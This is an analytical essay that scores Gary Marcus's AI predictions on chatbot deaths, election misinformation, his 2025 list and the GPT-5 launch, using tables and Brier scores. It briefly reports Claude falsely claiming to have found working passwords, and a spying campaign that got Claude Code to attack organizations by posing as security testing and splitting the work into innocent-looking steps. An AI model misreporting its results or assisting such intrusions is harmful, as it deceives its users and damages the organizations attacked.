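In *WIRED* magazine's predictions for 2023, Marcus wrote that the year would bring the first death related to a chatbot. In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he recalls suggesting that it might be a suicide. He wrote the prediction in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT existed.

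In spring 2023 the press reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on the freely available model GPT-J. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive if not for the chatbot, and his psychiatrist also thought it was partly responsible. Marcus wrote in an essay about the case that the man had clearly been vulnerable already and that nobody could fully establish what caused his death. Marcus had expected the cause to be unclear when he made the prediction.

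The verdict depends on what "related" means. If it means that the chatbot caused the death, the forecast *cannot be scored*, in this case or perhaps in any other. If it means that people close to the case credibly hold the chatbot partly responsible, which is the more natural reading, the forecast is *right*. A looser standard would be too easy to meet, because once millions of people talk to chatbots, some of them will die by suicide for reasons that have nothing to do with the software.

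This is probably Marcus's best forecast from 2022, because it was specific, had a deadline, and concerned a risk few people were discussing at the time. He later predicted more such incidents, and more occurred. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a 14-year-old boy who died in 2024 and whose mother sued Character.AI, in the first US federal case to allege that a chatbot caused a user's death. In his later essay, Marcus counted at least eight wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, though courts will have to decide whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

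### The tidal wave of misinformation

Marcus's most dramatic forecast of December 2022, in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, was that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". He argued that misinformation was getting cheaper to produce. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month around the 2016 US election, while anyone could now buy a custom language model outright for less than $500,000, and the price would keep falling. Propagandists would not mind that the models made things up. He expected governments and other bad actors to attack social media and build fake websites at a volume nobody had seen before.

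Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the opposite three months later, after someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant only for researchers. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), they agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies, which was already low, does not limit influence operations. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been available for years. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented case of anyone using one for disinformation, apart from a research study, though there were plenty of cases of students cheating and websites publishing machine-written filler.

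They said they could be wrong and named Marcus as someone likely to have good counterarguments. As a test, they proposed that people should reconsider the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months. A colleague asked whether malicious users might just be better at hiding. They thought this implausible, because software could detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk. Reports are still an imperfect measure, since the most successful operations may go unreported.

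The 2024 elections were a much larger test for both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the same deception would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI, for example by hiring an actor or someone skilled with Photoshop.

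They also argued that false stories mostly persuade people who already want to believe them, so additional stories just compete for the same audience. Crude fakes made without AI persuade that audience well enough. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the US election, found such fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content.

The review has weaknesses, some of which its authors mention. They were grading their own prediction. The database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries. The introduction first said that most of the AI use was not deceptive, which they later corrected to half. The cost comparison is also less damaging to Marcus than it looks, because his argument was about volume, and a few hundred dollars, though little for a single fake, is a lot for each of 100,000. The man who cloned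 President Biden's voice for a robocall to New Hampshire voters said that it took him 20 minutes and cost $1.

That detail comes from Tuquero (2024), *'Not the AI election'*, an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact that independently reached much the same conclusion. The expected avalanche of AI misinformation "never materialized". Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Even foreign governments relied more on actors in staged videos than on AI.

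Some of the experts Tuquero interviewed partly credited precautions. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections, and AI companies said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. If so, people like Marcus may have helped to prevent what they predicted, which would make their warnings more valuable but no more accurate as forecasts.

The explanation is also unsettled. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes influencers and political consultants who kept their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because a hidden smear could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. The paper explicitly contrasts these motives with Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on cost and distribution. Kapoor and Narayanan may have been right about the outcome while identifying only some of the reasons for it.

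Marcus acknowledged in his January 2025 review that the effects had so far been less than he feared, but maintained that AI-generated misinformation had become increasingly widespread. His wording barely allows for this distinction between quantity and effect. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, which has much the same text, the models are "almost certain to flood society", which could refer to quantity alone, but "overrun" implies that society can't cope. His forecast is *partly right* because he predicted the direction of the change but badly overestimated its size. Narayanan and Kapoor's is *right* for elections through the end of 2025, although they used "tidal wave" as vaguely as he did.

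### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

AI was much more prominent in the US midterm elections of November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports these figures and the project's view that its count was almost certainly too low. Many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards with slogans such as "Celebrate 9/11".

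This huge increase makes the forecast "AI won't matter much in elections" look less safe than it did in 2024. But an ad made with AI is not necessarily misinformation, and the total averages more than $600,000 per ad. AI made these ads cheap to produce. If campaigns spent most of the total on getting them seen, that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that distribution is the bottleneck.

A foreign operation from the same autumn is closer to what Marcus had in mind. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The writing was good enough for real editors to publish, so the operatives didn't need their own way to distribute it. Still, a few people could have written that many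 articles without AI.

Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, which counts against Marcus's 2022 statement that language models are poor at fighting misinformation. But most of them could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

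Marcus had also warned in 2022 that propagandists wanted a world in which people cannot tell what to trust. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts now worry about this as well as about voters falling for fakes. It was already happening on a small scale in 2024, when Donald Trump falsely said that a photo of a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that this danger was real but left it out of their review. A count of deepfakes would not include Trump's claim anyway, because the photo was genuine.

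## Scoring a full yearly list: Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025

Marcus's next list, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, was much easier to score than the seven short phrases of March 2024. He wrote mostly in full sentences, gave every item the same deadline, and sorted the items by confidence (17 high, 6 medium and 2 low). He offered the list as an answer to Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025.

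Many items contain several claims, and one false claim reduces an item to *partly right*, even if it looks like an aside. In three items, Marcus wrote only that something "could" or "may well" happen. Read literally, these could not turn out false, but he gave each a confidence level, so it seems fair to treat them as forecasts, with that confidence, that the thing would happen.

Most of the items take little judgment to score. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of other people's AI forecasts, Taylor rated a version of Musk's forecast "mostly false". Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, reported that people again filled the halls of the radiologists' annual meeting that December. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that neither of two versions of o3 scored above 3% on a set of puzzles, each of which at least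 two people had solved within two attempts. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who was willing to call o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a "jagged" form of AGI but thought people often still needed expertise to tell where the models worked.

### The 25 verdicts

High confidence:

| | Forecast for 2025 | Evidence at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AGI | No system matched people across the board | right |
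| 2 | No system solves more than 4 of the Marcus-Brundage tasks | Perhaps one task solved, according to Taylor | right |
| 3 | Profits from AI models modest or nonexistent; chipmakers do well | OpenAI and Anthropic lost money while Nvidia made record profits | right |
| 4 | Little US consumer protection; the world looks more to Europe | Congress passed no general AI law, but Europe moved to delay its own rules | partly right |
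| 5 | AI safety institutes advise but have little power to stop dangerous models | The US and UK institutes dropped "safety" from their names and still could not block a release | right |
| 6 | AI stays unreliable | Users still needed expertise to know when to trust it | right |
| 7 | Hallucinations continue | In OpenAI's own tests, o3 made up facts about people more often than o1 | right |
| 8 | Reasoning errors continue | o3 failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the best system at year's end still failed almost half | right |
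| 9 | Agents hyped but far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Coding agents became useful, while general ones often failed | right |
| 10 | Humanoid robots hyped, but none close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons* | The company 1X took orders for a home robot that still needed remote human operators for harder chores | right |
| 11 | OpenAI keeps previewing products months early | In July it announced a model with a gold-medal score in the International Mathematical Olympiad and said it would not release it for months | right |
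| 12 | Few if any radiologists replaced | Radiologists were still at work, as Klenske reported | right |
| 13 | Driverless cars in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | Waymo served five US metropolitan areas, but Chinese services were of similar size | partly right |
| 14 | Copyright lawsuits continue | *The New York Times* was still suing OpenAI | right |
| 15 | Power use rises, and few companies are open about theirs | Google published an energy figure for a typical text request, but few others gave comparable detail | right |
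| 16 | AI replaces under 10% of workers, probably under 5% | US unemployment stayed below 5% | right |
| 17 | His three predictions about o3 hold | o3 impressed people but proved uneven | right |

Medium confidence:

| | Forecast for 2025 | Evidence at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | No technical moat; US, Chinese and some European models converge | Chinese models came within months of the leaders, but European ones trailed | partly right |
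| 19 | Few companies and fewer consumers adopt o3 widely, because of price and robustness | Few ChatGPT users chose reasoning models, but the price fell sharply | partly right |
| 20 | Companies experiment, but production use at scale stays tentative | Most large users had not scaled AI across the business | right |
| 21 | Valuations of major AI companies start to fall | They rose | wrong |
| 22 | Sora still has trouble with physics | OpenAI said that its successor, Sora 2, still made plenty of mistakes | right |
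| 23 | Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | The answer depends on what counts as neurosymbolic | cannot be scored |

Low confidence:

| | Forecast for 2025 | Evidence at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | A large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important causal role | AI did most of the work in a spying campaign that breached a few targets | partly right |
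| 25 | No "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap across the board | GPT-5 came out, but few people saw it as such a leap | right |

That makes 18 right, 5 partly right, 1 wrong and 1 that cannot be scored.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

The second item refers to a bet that Marcus had made two days before the new year. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

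- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it without inventing anything
- read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without obvious hallucinations
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
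- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human help
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays, also with little or no help
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again with little or no help
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

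If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The system need not be exactly the same for every task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges decides, and it can credit a task nobody has attempted if a system could have done it with reasonable resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

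The prediction for 2025 was narrower, because it would fail only if one system solved more than four of the ten tasks. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but did not see four that it could pass. Marcus wrote that the number might be zero. Neither count is precise, because no panel had met and nobody had run all ten tests, but Marcus's prediction holds even if Taylor missed three tasks that AI could pass.

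In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But the site's users also gave a 99% chance that AI would manage the novel by 2030, and a 90% chance that it would manage the mathematical proofs.

Progress on the coding task was fast in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished a programming job in 14 hours for $251. The organizations that built the test estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. In July, models still could not solve its hardest jobs. The bet also requires reliability. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the slightly older Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, but solved only four of them reliably. Learning a new game seemed further off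 that summer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and the models struggled.

### Agents that were useful but not reliable

The industry would have disputed item 9 most strongly at the start of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this forecast had failed. Coding agents were good at long programming jobs, but nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of office work. In one of Newport's examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

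The venture capital firm Radical Ventures, which was more optimistic than Marcus, had predicted that web-browsing agents would become the next big consumer product. It marked that prediction wrong in December 2025, after OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies had launched such agents without serious mainstream adoption.

The agents did improve a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during the year. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of small repairs to real software, reached 80.9%. These figures support the comment by a reader of Newport's essay that agents had gone from barely useful to quite competent.

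Marcus predicted that agents would be unreliable except in "very narrow use cases", and he was right, even about coding, which is not a narrow use. A coding agent that fails one small repair in five is unreliable, even if programmers find it extremely useful because they can run the code and throw away the bad attempts. A computer agent that fails more than a quarter of simple tasks is also unreliable, and its user may not notice a failure until later, such as when the wrong ticket arrives. But the forecast would have been right at almost any rate of progress short of a breakthrough, and someone who read it as advice to ignore coding agents would have made a bad decision.

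### Profits, revenue and production use

Marcus had predicted modest profits for 2024, and critics counted Nvidia's earnings against him. In his 2025 forecast, he explicitly excluded chipmakers and allowed for profits to be "nonexistent", which left little to dispute.

The strongest evidence against item 3 is revenue growth, which would have badly surprised a reader who took Marcus's "modest profits" to mean weak demand. Epoch AI put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, almost five times the figure of about $6.4 billion a year earlier. (Annualized revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its current rate.) The median forecaster in a survey by the publication AI Digest had expected $16 billion, even though those forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI.

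But revenue is not profit, and the companies' spending grew too. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that each model, considered as its own business, can earn more than it cost to train, and that the company still shows a loss because it is already paying for a much larger successor. If so, there were "profits from AI models" in a sense. But the companies did not publish accounts that would let anyone check this, and a firm that must keep paying for the next model can't hold on to the profit from the last one. In the ordinary sense of "profits", the item is *right*.

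Item 20, on production use, is more testable than the similar 2024 prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption", which could not be scored. Marcus contrasted experiments with systems that companies had scaled out in the real world, and some surveys measure that difference. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in November 2025, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but nearly two-thirds said their organizations had not yet begun scaling it across the enterprise.

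Software development is again the exception, because many companies used AI for it every day. Some scorers would take off half a point for that, but "tentative" still seems a fair description of the typical company in the survey, so the verdict is *right*.

### Who used o3, and what counts as neurosymbolic

The first of Marcus's two sets of predictions about o3, which became item 17, dates from the hour before OpenAI announced the model. He went through these predictions the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. Roughly, he expected people to be amazed, the limits to become clear once people could try the model themselves, and the model to do best in areas like mathematics, where a company can generate practice problems in bulk. The first part had already come true by January, so it was no longer a forecast. The rest held up well. When o3 came out in April,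 Marcus complained in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* that none of the released versions could reliably match the December demonstration.

In item 19, Marcus predicted that few companies, and even fewer consumers, would adopt o3 widely, because it would be too expensive for what it could reliably do. At the time, he had seen one estimate of $1,000 per use. OpenAI launched o3 at $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and cut the price by 80% in June, after which a long answer cost a few cents.

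Enthusiasts took to o3 immediately. The blogger TheZvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, expected to use it most of the time despite worries about its hallucinations. But most people did not use it. In August, Altman said that before GPT-5 arrived, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and about 7% of its Plus subscribers had used a reasoning model on a given day. Free users had little access to o3, and many subscribers never changed the default setting, so price per use can't be the main reason. GPT-5 then replaced o3 in ChatGPT before slower adopters could take it up. Marcus was right about how few people would use o3 and mostly wrong about why, so the item is *partly right*.

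Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which underlie language models, with explicit rules or logic like those in ordinary software. Marcus has advocated it for decades. He predicted that it would become "much more prominent" in 2025, but at the end of the year he wrote that it was "starting to rise", which is a weaker claim.

The result depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. Marcus argued in July 2025 that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated the idea, because they did better when they could write and run computer code, which follows exact rules. If a language model that runs code is neurosymbolic, the approach was widespread by the end of 2025. But ChatGPT had been able to run code since 2023, so by that definition the approach was already prominent when he made the forecast. If the word covers only systems that researchers deliberately built around symbolic reasoning, they remained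 a small part of the field, with some impressive results in mathematics. It is hard to describe an outcome that both Marcus and his critics would have accepted as a failure, so the item *cannot be scored*.

### Falling valuations and a large cyberattack

Item 21 is the clearest miss on the list. Marcus thought 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. According to Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, they "soared higher still". Marcus had also quoted the old warning that markets can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent, but his forecast still got the timing wrong. Some AI-related shares, particularly Oracle's, fell a long way after September, but the forecast was about the major AI companies as a group.

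Scoring the cyberattack in item 24 takes more judgment. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers pretended to be testing the targets' security and broke the work into small, innocent-looking steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and described the campaign as a large-scale cyberattack. It also said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

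So generative AI played an important causal role, probably a more direct one than most people expected in January. Whether the attack was "large-scale" depends on whether that refers to the number of targets or the damage. Brundage had expected 2025 to bring AI capabilities that could cause a disaster with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor judged that forecast "likely false". No damage close to that scale had been publicly reported by the end of the year. *Partly right* seems a fair score for Marcus's prediction, though a scorer who went by Anthropic's own description of the attack would call it right.

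### Sixteen out of seventeen

At the end of 2025, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct. The host of the podcast Keen On America called his warnings "eerily accurate".

Marcus did not say which prediction he had missed. That is an odd omission in a post about his own accuracy, since readers would learn more about his judgment from the miss than from most of the hits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose forecasts about robots and cars Marcus cites with approval, reports his errors better. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has sections near the top on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed eight years earlier.

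Two of the seventeen look like the best candidates for misses. In item 13, Marcus placed driverless cars "mainly in the West". By the end of October 2025, the Chinese company Baidu was reporting more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, about as many as Waymo had reported in the spring, and other Chinese companies ran services too. In item 4, he predicted that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance on regulation. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months. Other countries had borrowed ideas from Europe's AI law, but it is hard to argue that its influence was still growing by then.

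The first half of item 4 was right. Consumers in most of the country had little protection, although California passed several AI laws that year. In December, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order did not ban states from regulating AI, though Radical Ventures described it that way.

With half a point for each of these two items, Marcus scores 16 out of 17, the same as his own figure. A harsher scorer could also take half a point off the forecast about agents, because of coding, and half a point off the one about previews, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on the day it announced it. That would leave 15, so his count is accurate to within a point or so.

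The 94% that Marcus reported covers only his high-confidence predictions. On the six medium-confidence ones, he gets 3 out of the 5 points that can be scored, and this group includes the single plain failure. His total for the whole list is 20.5 out of 24, or 85%.

Some predictions in the top tier also overlap. In items 6, 7 and 8, Marcus predicts that AI will remain unreliable, keep hallucinating and keep reasoning badly, but a model that hallucinates or reasons badly is unreliable by definition. Counting the three as one forecast leaves 15 in the top tier.

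Thirteen of those 15 are fully right and the other two are partly right. The percentage hardly changes, but the list contains fewer than 25 separate tests of Marcus's judgment.

### A Brier score for the list

Marcus gave no percentages, so we assume that high confidence means 90%, medium 65% and low 30%. He might reject all three numbers.

Calculating a Brier score also requires a yes or no outcome for each forecast. The strict choice is to count *partly right* as a no, because a statement with a false part is false. Item 23 is excluded because it has no verdict.

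| Tier | p | Came true | Failed | Sum of (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 15 | 2 | 15 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.77 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 2 | 3 | 2 × 0.1225 + 3 × 0.4225 = 1.51 |
| Low | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 |
| All | | 18 | 6 | 3.86 |

Dividing 3.86 by 24 gives a score of 0.161, better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Beating a forecaster who expected 2025 to look like 2024 would be a harder test. Two phrases, about Europe and "the West", account for 1.62 of the 3.86, a penalty Marcus could have avoided by leaving them out.

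The probabilities assumed for the high and low tiers both seem too low. Marcus was surely more than 90% confident that hallucinations would continue. Assigning 30% to the low tier implies that he saw a 70% chance of a huge, GPT-5-level leap in 2025, which is hard to believe. By "low confidence" he probably meant that he was unsure, not that he thought the prediction unlikely. Probabilities of 99%, 75% and 50% may be closer to his real opinions.

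| Treatment of *partly right* | 90%, 65%, 30% | 99%, 75%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 0.161 | 0.178 |
| Counts as a success | 0.086 | 0.055 |

Changing the probabilities moves the score by at most 0.03. Changing how five *partly right* verdicts are counted moves it by 0.075 under the first set of probabilities and 0.12 under the second. Most of the uncertainty in the score therefore comes from the wording of the forecasts, and stating percentages alone would not have removed it.

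The tiers were only partly in the right order. With half points, the high tier scored 94%, the medium tier 60% and the low tier 75%. Marcus clearly knew which of his forecasts were safest. The low tier came out above the medium one, but it has only two items, and if each had a 30% chance, at least one would come true about half the time. The medium tier's result under the strict count isn't very surprising either, because five independent forecasts at 65% produce two hits or fewer about 24% of the time.

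### The list for 2026

In the same post as his self-assessment, Marcus published six predictions for 2026 and a seventh about the other six. This is how they stood in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Holding for 2026; the second year is open |
| Humanoid robots for the home are "all demo and very little product" | Open until the end of the month; sales and unaided use in homes would settle it |
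| No country takes a decisive lead in generative AI | Holding |
| Work on new approaches, such as world models and neurosymbolic AI, escalates | Too vague to score |
| People will know 2025 as the year of the peak bubble | Some support from share prices, but not settled |
| The backlash grows, and AI becomes a midterm election issue for the first time | Right about the election |
| These predictions turn out less accurate than those for 2025 | Depends on the others |

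Marcus doubted that many people would publicly disagree with the first forecast, but Taylor's collection shows that several did. Musk said digital superintelligence would come in 2026 "for sure" if it did not come in 2025, and another forecaster, David Patterson, saw "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026. Those forecasts look wrong, at least if AGI has to match people at nearly everything. But Marcus's forecast also runs through 2027, and its second half is much riskier than he made it sound, after a year in which AI became able to finish weeks of programming work in hours.

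*How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, put US firms about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is real but not decisive, and nothing in 2026 made it decisive.

Marcus's bubble forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it is about what people "will" call 2025 and sets no date by which they must do so. He wrote that Wall Street had begun to lose confidence in generative AI that year, and that people would see the excitement over Oracle in September as the beginning of the end. He added that valuations "may go up before they fall", though a bubble whose prices are still rising has not peaked in the ordinary sense. The fall in Oracle's shares and the losses across AI-related companies that Baker described in November 2026 fit Marcus's account of when confidence began to weaken, but they do not show that 2025 was the peak for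 the industry as a whole.

His forecast about the midterms was bolder. At the end of 2025, very few Americans considered AI a leading political problem. Epoch AI reports that only about 0.6% named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, while forecasters had expected 2%. But Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025) cited a venture capitalist who warned his colleagues that the whole country was polarized against tech, and predicted that the backlash would grow.

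Marcus was *right* that AI would be an election issue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, described it as newly prominent, with candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged in November that AI had not seemed to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but Marcus had not predicted that it would.

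He was less definite about the president, who he said "may eventually" distance himself from AI because of the backlash. Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* quotes a firmer forecast from his piece for *Politico Magazine*, that by the end of 2026 Trump "will have begun to distance himself" from the strongly pro-industry policies of 2025. That version has a deadline, but scoring it still requires a rule for what counts as distance. Withdrawing the order against state AI laws would clearly qualify, and a few critical remarks about AI companies probably should not.

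## The prediction that GPT-5 would disappoint

In January 2025, Marcus wrote that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model all year. This was one of the two forecasts in which he had least confidence, but it brought him the most praise that year. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, many people found it underwhelming, and within days journalists and even some of his opponents said he had been right all along.

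That claim combines three propositions:

1. GPT-5 would fall short of expectations.
2. It would keep the known faults of earlier models.
3. Its shortfall would show that AI progress had stalled.

Several well-informed reviewers agreed that GPT-5 was a letdown and still made mistakes, but denied that progress had stalled. Settling that dispute also requires evidence from other models and from the period after the launch.

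### What the skeptics said beforehand

The second half of Marcus's January item attracted less attention but is more informative, because it describes where models would improve. Marcus wrote that instead of a huge leap across the board, there might be more models like o1, which were quite good at tasks for which companies could create high-quality practice data but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other things.

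In *AGI isn't coming in 2025*, Marcus (2025) also doubted that GPT-5 would appear that year. He reported that an unnamed person who knew OpenAI well had told a conference to expect GPT-4.5 soon and had not mentioned GPT-5. Marcus concluded that GPT-5 "may well not emerge this year". The words "may well" make this prediction hard to score, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it, because GPT-5 came out in August.

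By late July, Marcus thought the release was close, and he republished his December 2022 essay about GPT-4 with the name changed to GPT-5. Its seven complaints got most of the attention. But before listing them, Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would be "a lot better than GPT-4" and would totally eclipse it, and he guaranteed that it would blow people's minds. So two weeks before the launch, the best-known skeptic was predicting an impressive model with old faults rather than a disappointment.

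An essay in another newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, came closer to what happened. *GPT-5*, also published before the launch, set out to explain how the model could be both good and disappointing.

Zitron's position is harder to establish, because "GPT-5" meant different models at different times. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, a late 2024 post in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he wrote that he had long expected diminishing returns from adding data and computing power. He cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models, including OpenAI's Orion, "otherwise known as GPT-5".

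That was a reasonable description at the time. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that Orion never showed the across-the-board improvement this would have required. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Marcus called it "a nothing burger" in *Hot take*. In a sense, the model people had been waiting for had already disappointed them more than five months before OpenAI launched GPT-5.

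Zitron's remark about Orion was therefore about GPT-4.5, and it described reported trouble instead of predicting it. The prediction that Luu reassigned to GPT-4.5 is no more useful, because Luu still found its wording unclear after rereading the post. These remarks cannot be scored as forecasts about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August.

Altman had also publicly described GPT-5 as a system that would integrate much of OpenAI's existing technology, including o3, in a statement of 12 February that Willison (2025) reproduces. Careful readers therefore had six months' warning not to expect a giant new model.

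### The launch

Altman did little to keep expectations down. Before the livestream, he posted an image of the Death Star from the Star Wars film *Rogue One*, and the image drew almost six million views. In *GPT-5*, Marcus quotes Altman as saying on the stream that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student, GPT-4o perhaps like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

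The presentation went badly. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus pointed out that the bars in at least two of the charts didn't match the numbers, and that a chart about deception was deceptive or confused. Zitron repeated a joke about "chart crimes" the next day. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought well of the model, called the release messy and complained of bugs in the live demonstrations.

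The router was a larger problem. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that switched between them. The router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it might need, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It was supposed to improve by learning from signals such as when users switched models themselves. It was meant to replace a menu of models that Altman called a "very confusing mess".

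At first the router often worked poorly. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, believed it sometimes sent parts of one question to different models. This would explain contradictory answers, though he could not confirm it. Ethan Mollick complained that users who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within the same conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that on one independent index, GPT-5 ranked first at its highest reasoning setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

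Zitron saw the router as a way for OpenAI to save money. In *The Enshittification of Generative AI*, he reported that subscribers to the $20 plan had gone from six models to two, with a limit of 200 messages a week to the reasoning model. He suspected that OpenAI would use the cheapest model whenever it could. He also dismissed GPT-5 as much the same product the company had been selling for a year or two. Both claims describe a product that was already out, so neither is a forecast.

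Many users were also angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. Some had treated it as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. More than 4,000 people signed a petition within days to get it back, according to Newport. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, repaired the router and raised the usage limits. At a dinner with reporters the following week, Altman admitted that the company had botched parts of the rollout.

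The petition is weak evidence about GPT-5's abilities, because people can become attached to a model's personality and miss it even if the replacement is more capable. Less than two weeks before the launch, people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for one of Anthropic's retired Claude models, and mourners said they missed its voice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* treats that funeral as a preview of the reaction to GPT-5.

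### What the Polymarket contract measured

Marcus's most striking evidence of the disappointment came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. He reported that OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of August, as implied by the bets, fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. These percentages are market prices, so a contract that costs 75 cents and pays a dollar if OpenAI wins implies a chance of about 75%.

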